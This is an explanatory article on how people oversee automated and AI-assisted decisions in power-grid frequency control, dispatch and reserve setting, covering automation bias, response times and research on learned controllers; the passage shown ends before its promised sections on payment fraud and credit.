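# Human oversight of AI in power grid balancing, payment fraud screening and bank credit and market-risk decisions

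## What can a person oversee when a machine decides faster than people can?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people with an assigned role watch what the system does and step in to prevent or limit harm. Power grids, payment networks and banks all depend on it, and all use software for decisions that are too fast or too numerous for staff to make one by one. A system operator, the organisation that keeps a power grid balanced and secure in real time, runs control loops that correct errors within seconds. An issuer, the bank that gave a customer a payment card, approves or declines each purchase while the customer waits. Lenders score loan applications by computer, and banks' trading arms run models that estimate how much they could lose on the markets. Some of this software is AI in the present sense, but much of the fastest software is older and simpler.

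In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so mostly creates an illusion of control.

### Three forms of oversight

"Human in the loop" means a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. For example, a control engineer confirms an instruction before it goes to a power station, a fraud analyst decides whether to release a held payment, and a loan officer approves a loan.

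"Human on the loop" means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An engineer can switch an automatic control loop to manual, an analyst can freeze an account during a run of suspicious payments, and a credit officer can stop an automatic approval before the bank pays out.

Oversight of the model means people set the system's limits, test it, monitor its results and can withdraw it, without seeing individual decisions. Grid engineers choose the frequency at which a relay cuts off demand. An issuer chooses the threshold score at which its system switches from approving payments to declining them. A bank retires a credit model whose forecasts no longer match actual defaults.

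A person is "in the loop" if a machine's decision takes effect only when they approve it, and "on the loop" if it takes effect unless they stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. An approval button and a short veto window can look nearly the same on a screen, but if the person does nothing, the decision is blocked in the first case and goes through in the second. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become, so a person can be in the loop without thinking about the decision. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require more than placing a person in the loop.

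Baum and Laux also count reviewing logs afterwards and setting limits beforehand as ways of being on the loop, and oversight of the model consists of these two activities. In their example, nobody can correct a self-driving car's emergency stop while it happens, but someone who can adjust the trigger distance in advance still influences it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop" and notes that it scales well but detects harm to individuals late. If an honest shopper's card is declined today, the people in charge of the model see it as a tiny change in the monthly rate of false positives, or cases wrongly flagged.

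### Five kinds of software under one name

Vendors sell at least five different things as "AI", and each leaves the overseer something different to check.

A fixed rule takes a set action when a set condition holds. For example, under-frequency relays disconnect chosen customers within seconds or less once grid frequency falls to a preset value, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids.

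Classical feedback control measures an error and applies a correction proportional to its size. The governor on a power plant works this way. With the typical setting NERC describes, a frequency error of 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid would produce a correction equal to the plant's full output, so an error of 0.3 hertz produces a tenth of that.

Mathematical optimisation searches for the cheapest or best combination of actions within stated limits. Its standard use on a grid is dispatch, which means instructing power plants, batteries or consumers to change how much electricity they produce or use. The Australian Energy Regulator's *State of the energy market 2025* (2025) explains that the Australian operator takes the cheapest offers first, then more expensive ones until supply meets demand.

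Machine learning fits a formula to past cases and applies it to new ones. The output is often a score, such as the estimated chance that a payment is fraudulent or the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period (the probability of default, or PD).

Generative AI produces new text, code or images from a prompt. A bank might use it to draft a fraud case summary or a credit memo.

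An engineer can read a relay's setting and predict what the relay will do. An optimiser's answer is harder to follow, but the costs and limits it uses are written down. A learned model may contain no rule that anyone wrote, so its overseers have to judge it largely on its record over many cases. Generated text can be fluent and wrong, so somebody has to check it against the source documents.

### How much time there is

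Published rules set fairly exact response times for a power grid. Frequency response acts first, automatically changing output or demand to counter a change in grid frequency. Britain's grid operator, NESO, allows one second to full delivery for its two fastest services and ten seconds for a slower one, according to its *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)*. Automatic generation control (AGC) follows. This central loop adjusts selected power plants every few seconds to restore frequency and planned cross-border flows. According to NERC, such systems usually collect data every two to six seconds. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, says the Texas system makes an adjustment every four seconds.

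Dispatch is slow enough that people have done it by hand. Waqquas Bukhsh says in Utility Week's *Opening up balancing to batteries* that a British control-room engineer needs around 40 seconds to instruct one generating unit. Software can send instructions in bulk. Modo Energy, which analyses battery markets, reported a plan to run bulk dispatch for batteries six times an hour, with 25 to 50 instructions each time.

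| Decision | Time available | Rough number | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response | 1 to 10 seconds to full delivery (NESO limits) | Continuous, at every participating unit | Output goes back as frequency recovers; a customer's power cut has already happened |
| AGC | 4 seconds in Texas, from ESIG | Up to 21,600 adjustments a day at that pace | Yes, in the next cycle |
| Dispatch | 5 minutes in Australia, from the Australian Energy Regulator | 288 rounds a day there; 150 to 300 battery instructions an hour in the British plan, from Modo Energy | A later instruction can reverse it; the cost remains |
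| Card authorisation | A fraction of a second | Every card payment | The bank can refund a payment; a shopper who was refused may not return |
| Manual fraud review | Until the goods must ship or the bank must release the money | Only cases that the system sets aside | Yes, until goods or money are gone |
| Consumer credit | No physical limit; the applicant is waiting | Every application, usually many small ones | A lender can reconsider a refusal; it must recover a paid-out loan from the borrower |
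| Business credit | No physical limit; the lender can ask for more papers | Fewer and larger cases | As for consumer credit, with more money at stake in each case |
| Daily market-risk reporting | One trading day | One set of figures per portfolio per day | The bank can correct the figures, but not losses already made |

The dispatch row shows where approving decisions one at a time becomes impractical. At 40 seconds each, 150 to 300 instructions would take 100 to 200 minutes of work for every hour of operation, so two to four engineers would do nothing else. One engineer could approve each run as a whole, but would then be in the loop for the batch and not, in any useful sense, for the 25 to 50 instructions inside it. Modo Energy counted grouped battery instructions 126 times a day in the week after the software's relaunch, up from 94 the week before and close to the 144 that the planned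 six runs an hour would give.

People have time to think about rarer decisions. WattClarity's *Directions up to almost five a day* reports the head of Australia's grid operator as saying that it gave generators 1,800 directions in 2024. The operator may intervene this way when it considers it necessary, and people can weigh five directions a day one at a time.

People also need time to understand what a process is doing before they can make decisions about it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Australian dispatch runs six times in half an hour. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information. Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, with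 no role for people, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The bank rows differ from the others because a lender that decides on a loan in seconds has chosen that speed. Frequency response has to be fast because of the physics of the grid, and card payments have to be fast because a customer is waiting at the till. A lender could slow down for the cases where a person might help. Whether that would be worth the money depends on what the person adds.

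### What a useful intervention takes

The overseer first has to notice that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, which means picking out the cues that point to a bad decision from the many that do not. The cues have to reach the person in time and in one place, but automation can hide them. Bainbridge pointed out that a control loop keeps correcting for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until the loop can no longer correct it.

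An alarm shows an engineer that a value is out of range, but the right response depends on the cause. Bainbridge's argument about this applies to all the fast rows in the table. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

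The overseer needs time and authority to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this causal power and warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They add that the overseer needs enough self-control to stay attentive and follow through, and a real intention to reduce the risk. An employer can damage both, for example with the productivity targets that Gaube and colleagues mention, which reward quick acceptance of the machine's output.

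The last condition, that the person must have information the machine lacks, gets too little attention. Without that information, an override (a person's decision that replaces the one the system recommended or made) is a second opinion based on the same data, and often a worse one. A loan officer may have soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to put into numbers, such as the reason for an odd cash flow. A fraud analyst can phone the customer. Baum and Laux make a related distinction between people who judge a case separately from the system and people who judge it through the system's presentation of it. Only the separate judgement is much use as an independent check.

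Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let *e* be the share of machine decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of good decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose that the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those errors but also overturns 2% of the good decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions the machine gets 20 wrong. The reviewer puts 10 of them right and spoils about 20 others, which leaves about 30. The better the machine, the more careful the reviewer has to be with its good decisions. (The formula counts every error as equally costly. Where a missed error costs far more than a needless override, as with a blackout, a reviewer can be worth having even when the count goes up.)

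One remedy is to show people only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on its own if the set holds a single answer, and a person picks one if it holds several. On certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from that set.

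### How overseers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a flight experiment, published by Skitka and colleagues in 1999, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The bias leads people to act on bad advice and to overlook problems when the system raises no alarm. Experimenters can measure the first mistake fairly cleanly by recording a person's judgement before and after the machine's advice and counting how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, takes this measure from earlier research.

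Recent evidence confirms that automation bias exists, but not how large it is in professional work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. Labelling data for a study is very different from running a control room, and the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that the difference matters. Nine of its studies found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not had tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the studies that found bias in experts doing their real work found much weaker signs of it. Many of the stronger results came from paid online workers who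 had no stake in the answer and good reason to hurry. Findings on time pressure conflict, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*. Applying an error rate from an online experiment to a bank's fraud team would be a mistake. The finding about effort seems more likely to transfer, since an override that requires a written reason takes more work than a click on "accept".

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good machine advice. Sterz and colleagues attribute this to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in one's own ability. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be there on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

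Loss of vigilance has little to do with trust. Drawing on Norman Mackworth's experiments of around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are the usual answer, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. More than seventy years after Mackworth, Gaube and colleagues still list long passive monitoring among the tasks for which people are poorly suited.

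Loss of skill takes longer to appear. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Bainbridge worried that an expert who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something is wrong and the task is harder than usual. NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005), since revised, relied on this kind of takeover by requiring the organisations that balance North American grids to adjust generation by hand if AGC stopped working. Only the first people to supervise an automated system can draw on what they learned before it arrived. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely get to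 practise.

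## How is a power grid balanced second by second, and which parts use AI?

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so power stations must always produce as much as customers are using, plus what the wires lose as heat. Coal, gas, nuclear and hydro plants use heavy spinning generators that turn in step with one another. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators all slow down together. When a station fails, for example, customers keep drawing the same power, and for the first moments the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining generators.

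Grid frequency measures how fast the generators turn. European grids aim for 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 voltage cycles per second, and North American grids aim for 60 Hz. A frequency below the target means the grid is short of power, and one above it means there is too much. A power plant can measure frequency at its own terminals, so it can respond without waiting for a message from a control room.

### How fast frequency falls

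The speed of the fall depends on the size of the shortage and on how much energy the spinning machines hold:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × Ek)

Here f0 is the target frequency, ΔP is supply minus demand (negative in a shortage), and Ek is the stored rotational energy. The equation has a 2 because a spinning body's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

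Suppose a 50 Hz grid holds 120 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) of rotational energy and loses a power station that was producing 1 GW. Frequency falls at 50 × 1 / (2 × 120), or about 0.21 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49.5 Hz in about 2.4 seconds, by which time the rotating machines have given up 2.4 GW·s, or 2% of their energy. A control-room operator could not read an alarm, work out its cause and act on it in that time.

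Engineers call the full version of this relation the swing equation. The version in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a damping term, which accounts for the drop in some demand as frequency falls. Many motors, for example, slow down and use less power, which eases the fall in frequency.

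A grid's inertia is the resistance of its spinning machines to a change of speed. Wind and solar power reduce it. Solar panels have no moving parts, and wind turbines connect to the grid through an inverter, an electronic converter that responds to changes in frequency only if it is programmed to. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same disturbance then causes a faster and deeper change in frequency. With inertia of 60 GW·s instead of 120, the grid in the example would reach 49.5 Hz in 1.2 seconds. As a partial remedy, the paper describes programming the inverter to draw energy from the turbine's rotor for a short time, which supports the grid without an extra battery.

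### Frequency response: droop and batteries

Inertia only slows the fall. To stop it, plants have to add power, and most do so through a rule called droop:

ΔP = −(1/R) × (Δf / f0) × Prated

Here ΔP is the change in one plant's output, Δf the deviation from the target frequency, Prated the plant's full capacity and R its droop setting. The typical North American setting from the previous section is a droop of 5%, which means full output for a 3 Hz error on a 60 Hz grid. On a 50 Hz grid, a plant with that setting raises its output by 10% of its capacity when frequency is 0.25 Hz low, so replacing the lost 1 GW at that frequency would take 10 GW of plants, all with room to produce more.

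In that case frequency would settle at 49.75 Hz. Plants add power in proportion to how far frequency is below 50 Hz, so if it went back to 50 Hz they would withdraw the extra power and the shortage would return. Droop stops the fall, but another layer of control has to bring frequency back.

A conventional plant also takes time to deliver its response. In the diesel generator that Kamal and colleagues model, there is a delay while the governor moves a valve and another before the engine's power follows. A battery has no valve, and its inverter can apply the same droop formula almost at once. If the response to the 1 GW loss builds up evenly and nothing else helps, frequency falls by about 0.1 Hz when the response is complete after one second, the limit for NESO's two fastest services. It falls by about 1 Hz when the response takes ten seconds, the limit for the slower service. In a real grid,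 both kinds of service run together and damping also helps.

Wind and solar farms can take part too, but a farm that is already producing all the power it can is unable to add more when frequency is low. It can still cut output when frequency is high.

None of this needs machine learning. Mechanical governors applied the droop rule before digital computers existed. People oversee this layer by choosing the droop settings, deciding how much response to buy and testing whether the plants deliver it.

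### Automatic generation control

AGC has to look after both frequency and the scheduled exchange of power with neighbouring areas, as Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, explain. It combines the two aims in one number, the area control error (ACE):

ACE = (NIa − NIs) − 10 × B × (fa − fs)

NIa is the net power that the area is actually sending to its neighbours and NIs is the scheduled amount. Actual and scheduled frequency are fa and fs. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number that states how many megawatts the area should contribute for each 0.1 Hz of error, which is why the formula has a 10 in it. (North American operators also subtract a small correction for meter errors.)

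For example, suppose an area with a bias of −200 MW per 0.1 Hz has promised to export 1,000 MW. One of its plants fails, exports drop to 900 MW, and frequency is 0.02 Hz low. The export shortfall contributes −100 MW to ACE and the low frequency contributes −40 MW, so ACE is −140 MW and AGC raises output by 140 MW.

If the failure is in a neighboring area instead, frequency is again 0.02 Hz low, but the area's own plants have responded through droop and are sending 40 MW more than planned across the border. The first term of ACE is +40 MW and the second subtracts 40 MW, so ACE is zero and AGC does not reverse the extra exports. In the area with the failure, ACE reflects the whole shortage. Each area can therefore run its own control loop without a central computer to identify where the failure occurred.

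AGC usually responds to the error accumulated over time as well as its current size, so it keeps correcting until the error is gone. Wind and solar add to the corrections needed because their output changes between dispatch rounds. Batteries suit this work because they can switch quickly between charging and discharging, but they run out of charge if they have to supply power for too long.

This loop, too, is classical feedback control. Engineers choose the bias and decide which plants take part.

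### Dispatch

In its simplest form, dispatch software looks every few minutes for the cheapest set of outputs such that

- total output equals forecast demand,
- each plant stays between its minimum and maximum output and changes no faster than it can, and
- no power line carries more than its limit.

The limits can change the answer a good deal. Suppose demand is 1,000 MW. A wind farm offers 600 MW for free, one gas plant offers 300 MW at £60 per megawatt-hour and another offers 300 MW at £90. The cheapest solution uses all the wind, all of the cheaper gas and 100 MW of the more expensive gas, for £27,000 an hour. If the line from the wind farm can carry only 500 MW, the more expensive plant has to produce 200 MW and the cost rises to £36,000 an hour. In an example this small, an engineer can trace the increase to that one line.

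Real systems have many more plants and lines. Operators also want a dispatch that will still be safe after any single failure, so they check each one against a long list of possible faults. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Texas system operator, says this kind of calculation takes so long that staff have to limit how much they study in real time. ERCOT thinks machine learning might speed it up, but lists this only as a potential use.

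An optimiser can also work correctly and still give bad results because its input data are wrong. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its market came from faulty data going into the dispatch software. It was still checking for these errors with fixed rules, and some could go undetected for more than six months. In August 2025 ERCOT was developing a tool that uses statistics and machine learning to find them sooner. The tool checks the work of older automation and gives no instructions to power plants. This seems a sensible place to start, because a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time and a missed error leaves things no worse than before.

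The uncertainty of wind and solar output changes dispatch more than its variability does. Operators can schedule for sunset, but not for a bank of cloud that arrives an hour early. The dispatch software relies on forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, and machine learning has entered control rooms as a way to make them.

### Machine learning in forecasts and bids

Learned forecasts suit solar power well because satellite images show the clouds that affect its output. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) describes Quartz Solar, a tool that staff in the British control room now use to plan a day ahead and to make decisions in real time. Conventional forecasts rely on weather models that update every few hours and often miss quick changes in cloud cover. Quartz Solar combines weather data with live satellite images and refines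 its forecast minute by minute.

Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that developed the tool, claims that the tool is 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's previous solar forecasts, has halved large errors and avoids £30 million of balancing costs a year. The announcement does not specify how accuracy was measured or who made the comparison. The NESO manager quoted in it praises forecasts of up to 36 hours ahead but gives no error figure. If "2.8 times more accurate" refers to average error, the error fell by about 64%. NESO's adoption of the tool is good evidence that it found the tool useful, but how much better the tool is than the previous forecasts remains unclear without an independent comparison.

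ERCOT publishes the errors of its two forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts how much power will be used by large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can vary their use. Both forecasts matter for balancing because an empty battery cannot make up a shortage and a flexible consumer may switch off when prices rise. The tools average the results of seven kinds of model, update every hour and forecast up to a week ahead. In a typical week, the average error was 6.2% for battery charge and 6.6%, or 185 MW, for flexible load. Between 4 and 7 in the evening, however, the flexible-load error rose to 16%, or 449 MW, which is nearly half the size of the power station lost in the worked example.

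ERCOT retrains these models every day on the previous 240 hours (ten days) of data. They can adapt quickly to a new battery or data centre, but they are not trained on data from other seasons. ERCOT runs an additional neural network for some extreme weather conditions.

Models that nobody retrains get worse as the world changes. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the coronavirus restrictions, when average weekday peak demand fell by 10.4% between March and May 2020 in the area run by PJM, a large system operator in the eastern United States. The paper adds that a model can get worse gradually, which makes it hard to tell when staff should retrain it or fall back on another system.

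PJM also tested a machine-learning forecast of net interchange, the exchange with neighbours that appears in the ACE formula. The forecast did exceptionally well at some of the borders, and PJM planned to use it, but dropped the project because the volunteers who had built the model had other jobs and nobody else was there to evaluate and maintain it. That seems to have been the right decision, since the model would have run without oversight, however well it did in testing.

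Utilities, the companies that deliver power to customers, appear to use AI in similar ways. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that they use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Results that are uneven or impossible to audit hold back wider use.

Battery owners make money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, so their bidding programs have to predict prices and then plan charging and discharging within the battery's limits. Machine learning can supply the price forecast, and ordinary optimisation can do the planning. ERCOT's review mentions reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) as a possible way to choose bids. It also lists predicting when batteries will charge and discharge as a potential use for the system operator, which would then be partly forecasting the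 output of other companies' software.

### From a forecast error to the reserve that covers it

Suppose the morning forecast for a British summer day puts solar output at 8 GW at noon, and engineers schedule other plants to meet the rest of demand. Cloud then arrives early, and solar output drops to 7.2 GW over 20 minutes. The shortage grows by 40 MW a minute, much more slowly than when a power station fails. Frequency falls slightly, and droop response covers the shortage at first. The updated forecast shows the drop, and the next dispatch instructions call on reserve, which is spare capacity the operator has arranged in advance. As the reserve plants take over, frequency recovers and droop response becomes available again.

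If the operator has arranged too little reserve, the fast response has to keep making up for the solar power lost to the cloud. It may then be unavailable when a power station fails, which requires a response in less than 20 minutes.

The reserve a grid needs depends on how large its forecast errors tend to be. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 400 MW for demand and 300 MW for solar. If the two are independent, the combined error is √(400² + 300²), or 500 MW. If the errors also follow a bell curve, covering the shortage in all but one half-hour in 1,000 takes 3.09 times that, or about 1,550 MW. On a clear day the solar error might be only 100 MW, which would lower the requirement to about 1,270 MW. Under broken cloud it might be 500 MW, which would raise the requirement to about 1,980 MW. An operator that always holds the same reserve therefore either pays for more than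 it needs on clear days or runs a higher risk of shortage on cloudy ones.

Smith Institute's *Using explainable AI to reduce risk and improve efficiency* describes a model that recommends how much reserve NESO should hold in each half-hour. NESO's existing method changed reserve levels only twice a year, when the clocks changed. The new model learns from past forecasts and outcomes, and from data on weather, power flows and plant breakdowns. Engineers choose how much risk to accept. A dashboard shows them how much each condition contributed to the recommendation and how the risk would change if they held more or less reserve.

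The institute, which built the model, estimates that it could save more than 300 MW of reserve in each half-hour once it is in live use. The gap of about 700 MW between a clear and a cloudy day in the example above makes that figure plausible, but it is weak evidence that the saving would be achieved. A trial would have to show that the smaller reserve covered real shortages as often as the model predicted, and it would take a long time to observe enough of the rare ones.

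This design gives the engineer a real decision. The engineer has time to think, can see the trade-off on the screen, and can add reserve based on information that may not be in the model, such as that a particular plant has been running badly. The explanation is less useful for finding errors in the model itself, because it comes from the same data and calculation as the recommendation.

The same arithmetic shows that the better accuracy claimed for Quartz Solar would reduce reserve by much less than it reduces solar error. If a better forecast cut the solar error in the example by 64% (a factor of 2.8), from 300 MW to 107 MW, the reserve would fall by 17%, from about 1,550 MW to 1,280 MW, because the demand error would remain. Real forecast errors may also include more extreme misses than a bell curve predicts. Since reserve exists to cover the worst misses, the claim that Quartz Solar halved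 large errors matters more for reserve than the claim about general accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning for frequency control

Researchers have also tried to bring machine learning into the fast layers, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher. For frequency control, the score might be minus the size of the deviation from 50 Hz. A trained neural network can compute an action almost instantly, and unlike with droop control, the response need not be proportional to the error.

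The controller is trained in a simulator because trial and error on a live grid would be reckless. It must also be stable, meaning that its corrections make a disturbance die away. A controller that reacts too strongly or too late can make each swing in frequency wider than the last. Kamal and colleagues call stability under a neural network's control the key challenge for this research, and most recent work tries to guarantee it in some form.

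Liu and colleagues trained a controller for a battery. Before each command takes effect, a second neural network predicts whether it would make the battery's inverter and the grid disturb each other. If so, the software replaces the command with the nearest one that the network classifies as stable. In simulation, the largest frequency deviation was 0.73 Hz without the battery, 0.40 Hz with a controller that lacked this check and 0.44 Hz with the check, so the check slightly reduced performance. The researchers also ran commands from both controllers on a laboratory inverter connected to a device that imitates a grid. Currents oscillated under the unchecked commands but were steady under the corrected ones.

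The reported 100% stability without violations means that every command lay inside the region that the second network classified as stable. That network was right in 99.64% of validation cases, so it misclassified about one in 280. Moving a command to the nearest acceptable point also tends to put it near the edge of the region, where a classifier is most likely to be wrong. A stricter confidence threshold would add a margin of safety, but the guarantee would still depend on the network's accuracy.

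Kamal and colleagues train a neural network without trial and error. They use ordinary optimisation to work out good responses to many possible disturbances on a small grid with diesel and wind power, and the network then learns to imitate these responses. During training it must also satisfy a Lyapunov condition, which requires a quantity that measures how far the system is from rest to shrink at every step. This condition is a stronger kind of evidence than a good record in tests, because it covers every state of the model to which it applies.

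However, that model is simplified and has four variables. The condition also guarantees that the system will settle, but not that frequency will stay within its limits as it does. The limits come from the examples that the network imitates. In a more detailed simulation, frequency stayed close to the limits.

Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, work on the slower task of returning frequency to its target, which is the job of AGC. They start from a conventional controller that is already stable and let neural networks change only the parts that affect how frequency behaves before it settles, such as how far it dips. They prove that, under stated conditions, the system remains stable and still settles at the best operating point. This looks like a more promising approach for operators because the learned part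 cannot undo the properties that engineers rely on, provided the real grid meets those conditions.

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) reports a 99.6% reduction in accumulated area control error (ACE) on a simulated grid for New York and New England. But the simulator enforced the balance of power by itself, which kept frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller was running. The test therefore could not show which controller would handle a falling frequency better.

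*AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) trains a controller on a model of the UK grid to change how easily power flows along each line after a fault. It assumes that every transmission line has a device for doing this.

Two studies use recorded data from real grids. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on a 2013 PJM signal that told batteries when to charge and discharge. The learned controllers followed the signal with fewer of the deep cycles that wear batteries out. *DER Allocation without Load Prediction via Reinforcement Learning* (Al Makdah, Ramana and colleagues, 2026) uses Californian demand data to test a method that shares balancing work among groups of small power sources without a separate forecast, and reports accurate tracking. Because recorded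 data do not change in response to the controller, these tests can show whether a controller follows instructions at low cost, but not whether the grid would stay stable with thousands of such controllers on it.

None of these papers describes a system operator using a learned controller to regulate frequency. ERCOT names frequency control only as a possible use of reinforcement learning. *RL2Grid* (Donti, 2025) presents standard test problems designed with system operators and reports that existing methods struggle with the uncertainty, long planning horizons and hard physical limits of real grids. An operator could have run an unpublished trial, but the public evidence so far consists of simulations, recorded data and laboratory equipment.

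### Does AI balance the grid second by second?

Grids operated by the second long before AI, and the layers that do this still use other methods. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, however, says that AI systems that analyse data in real time are creating "a grid that operates by the second", much faster than people can respond.

| Layer | What determines the action | Role of machine learning |
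|---|---|---|
| Inertia | The physics of spinning machines | None |
| Frequency response | Droop and other settings chosen in advance | Simulations and laboratory tests |
| AGC | The area control error | Simulations |
| Dispatch | Optimisation within stated limits | Live forecasts, such as Quartz Solar, inform it |
| Reserve | A fixed rule or a chosen level of risk | The Smith Institute's model, built for NESO |

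The applications that RAND itself modelled do not work second by second either, but over hours and days. One adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings, and another moves electricity use to cheaper times of day. In a simulation of a very cold week in Europe, the first more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. The second had little effect on prices but reduced sharp swings in demand.

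Machine learning is now used mostly in the parts of the system where a person still has time to disagree with its output, but it affects the fast layers indirectly. If a learned forecast leads an operator to hold too little reserve, droop and AGC have less capacity to draw on when something fails. That mistake develops over minutes or hours, so engineers can compare the forecast with other forecasts and with actual conditions.

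A learned controller in the frequency loop would leave no such time, and testing one controller on its own would not be enough to approve it. RAND ran thousands of simulations of a power grid in which some operators had AI and others did not. As more operators had AI, the whole grid began to perform worse, because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves.

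## What do control-room operators decide when software recommends or issues the instructions?

In Britain, engineers still send the dispatch instructions, but software now makes many of the choices between plants. At NESO, known as ESO until 2024, a strategy team plans up to about four hours ahead and makes sure that enough plants will be running. An energy team then balances supply and demand in real time.

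According to NESO's *Answers to your questions*, a collection of its replies to battery owners and other companies, an algorithm calculates every five minutes how much power each "zone" should provide. A zone is a group of plants, not necessarily in the same area. For example, all the batteries in the country form one zone. The National Balancing Engineer checks these targets and passes them to the engineers who instruct the plants.

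ESO told the industry that, before the new software arrived, the engineer who controlled frequency and set every zone's target also dispatched the batteries. The algorithm produced no usable target for batteries until a change planned for October 2024, so engineers estimated one by hand. NESO (2026) lists an additional post for batteries in the energy team.

### From single instructions to batches

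Sending instructions one by one favours large plants. Holness-Mckenzie (2024), in *Balancing Mechanism*, compares two requests for 225 to 250 MW from batteries. In December 2023, engineers working by hand used six batteries, averaging 38 MW each. In January 2024, with the new software, they used 16, averaging 16 MW each. One account gives 40 seconds per instruction by hand, and at that rate six instructions take four minutes and 16 would take nearly eleven.

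On 22 December 2023 frequency fell suddenly, and the control room needed power at once. It called on Dinorwig, a large pumped-storage plant in Wales, instead of 33 batteries. Modo Energy calculates that Dinorwig cost £7,500 for six minutes of energy, about £2,000 (38%) more than the batteries would have cost. But Dinorwig could respond in time because the engineers needed to send it only four instructions, while the batteries would have needed 33. At 40 seconds per instruction, that is under three minutes for Dinorwig and 22 minutes for the batteries. Even at ESO's stated manual rate of two to three instructions a minute, instructing the batteries would have taken at least 11 minutes.

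"Bulk dispatch" removes most of this delay. Loukarakis and Dolan (2024), in *Balancing Programme Optimisation Stakeholder Focus Group*, describe the process:

1. Older software calculates a target for the whole system and for each zone.
2. Engineers compare the target with the state of the grid, decide how much risk to accept and set a requirement, which is the number of megawatts they want from the zone minute by minute.
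3. The optimiser looks for the cheapest way to meet the requirement, normally within about 60 seconds.
4. A second program turns the result into instructions that the plants can follow.
5. An engineer makes a "high level check" of the batch, and the instructions go out.

The optimiser uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard mathematical method that can handle both amounts and yes-or-no choices, such as whether to start a unit. It involves no machine learning. Engineers give it an upper and a lower limit because requiring an exact number of megawatts in every minute tends to cost more.

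An engineer cannot easily check such a batch. Suppose the grid needs 20 MW for ten minutes. One unit charges £80 per megawatt-hour but must run for at least half an hour, and another charges £120 but can stop at any time. The first would cost £800 and the second £400, so the optimiser rightly picks the unit with the higher price. Real batches combine many such conditions. In Loukarakis and Dolan's example, which required about 190 MW over 30 minutes, the optimiser left out some cheap units because of their minimum running times and reduced the output of others early to make room for more expensive ones. They admit that the reasons for choosing a more expensive unit "are not always obvious", even to someone with all the data.

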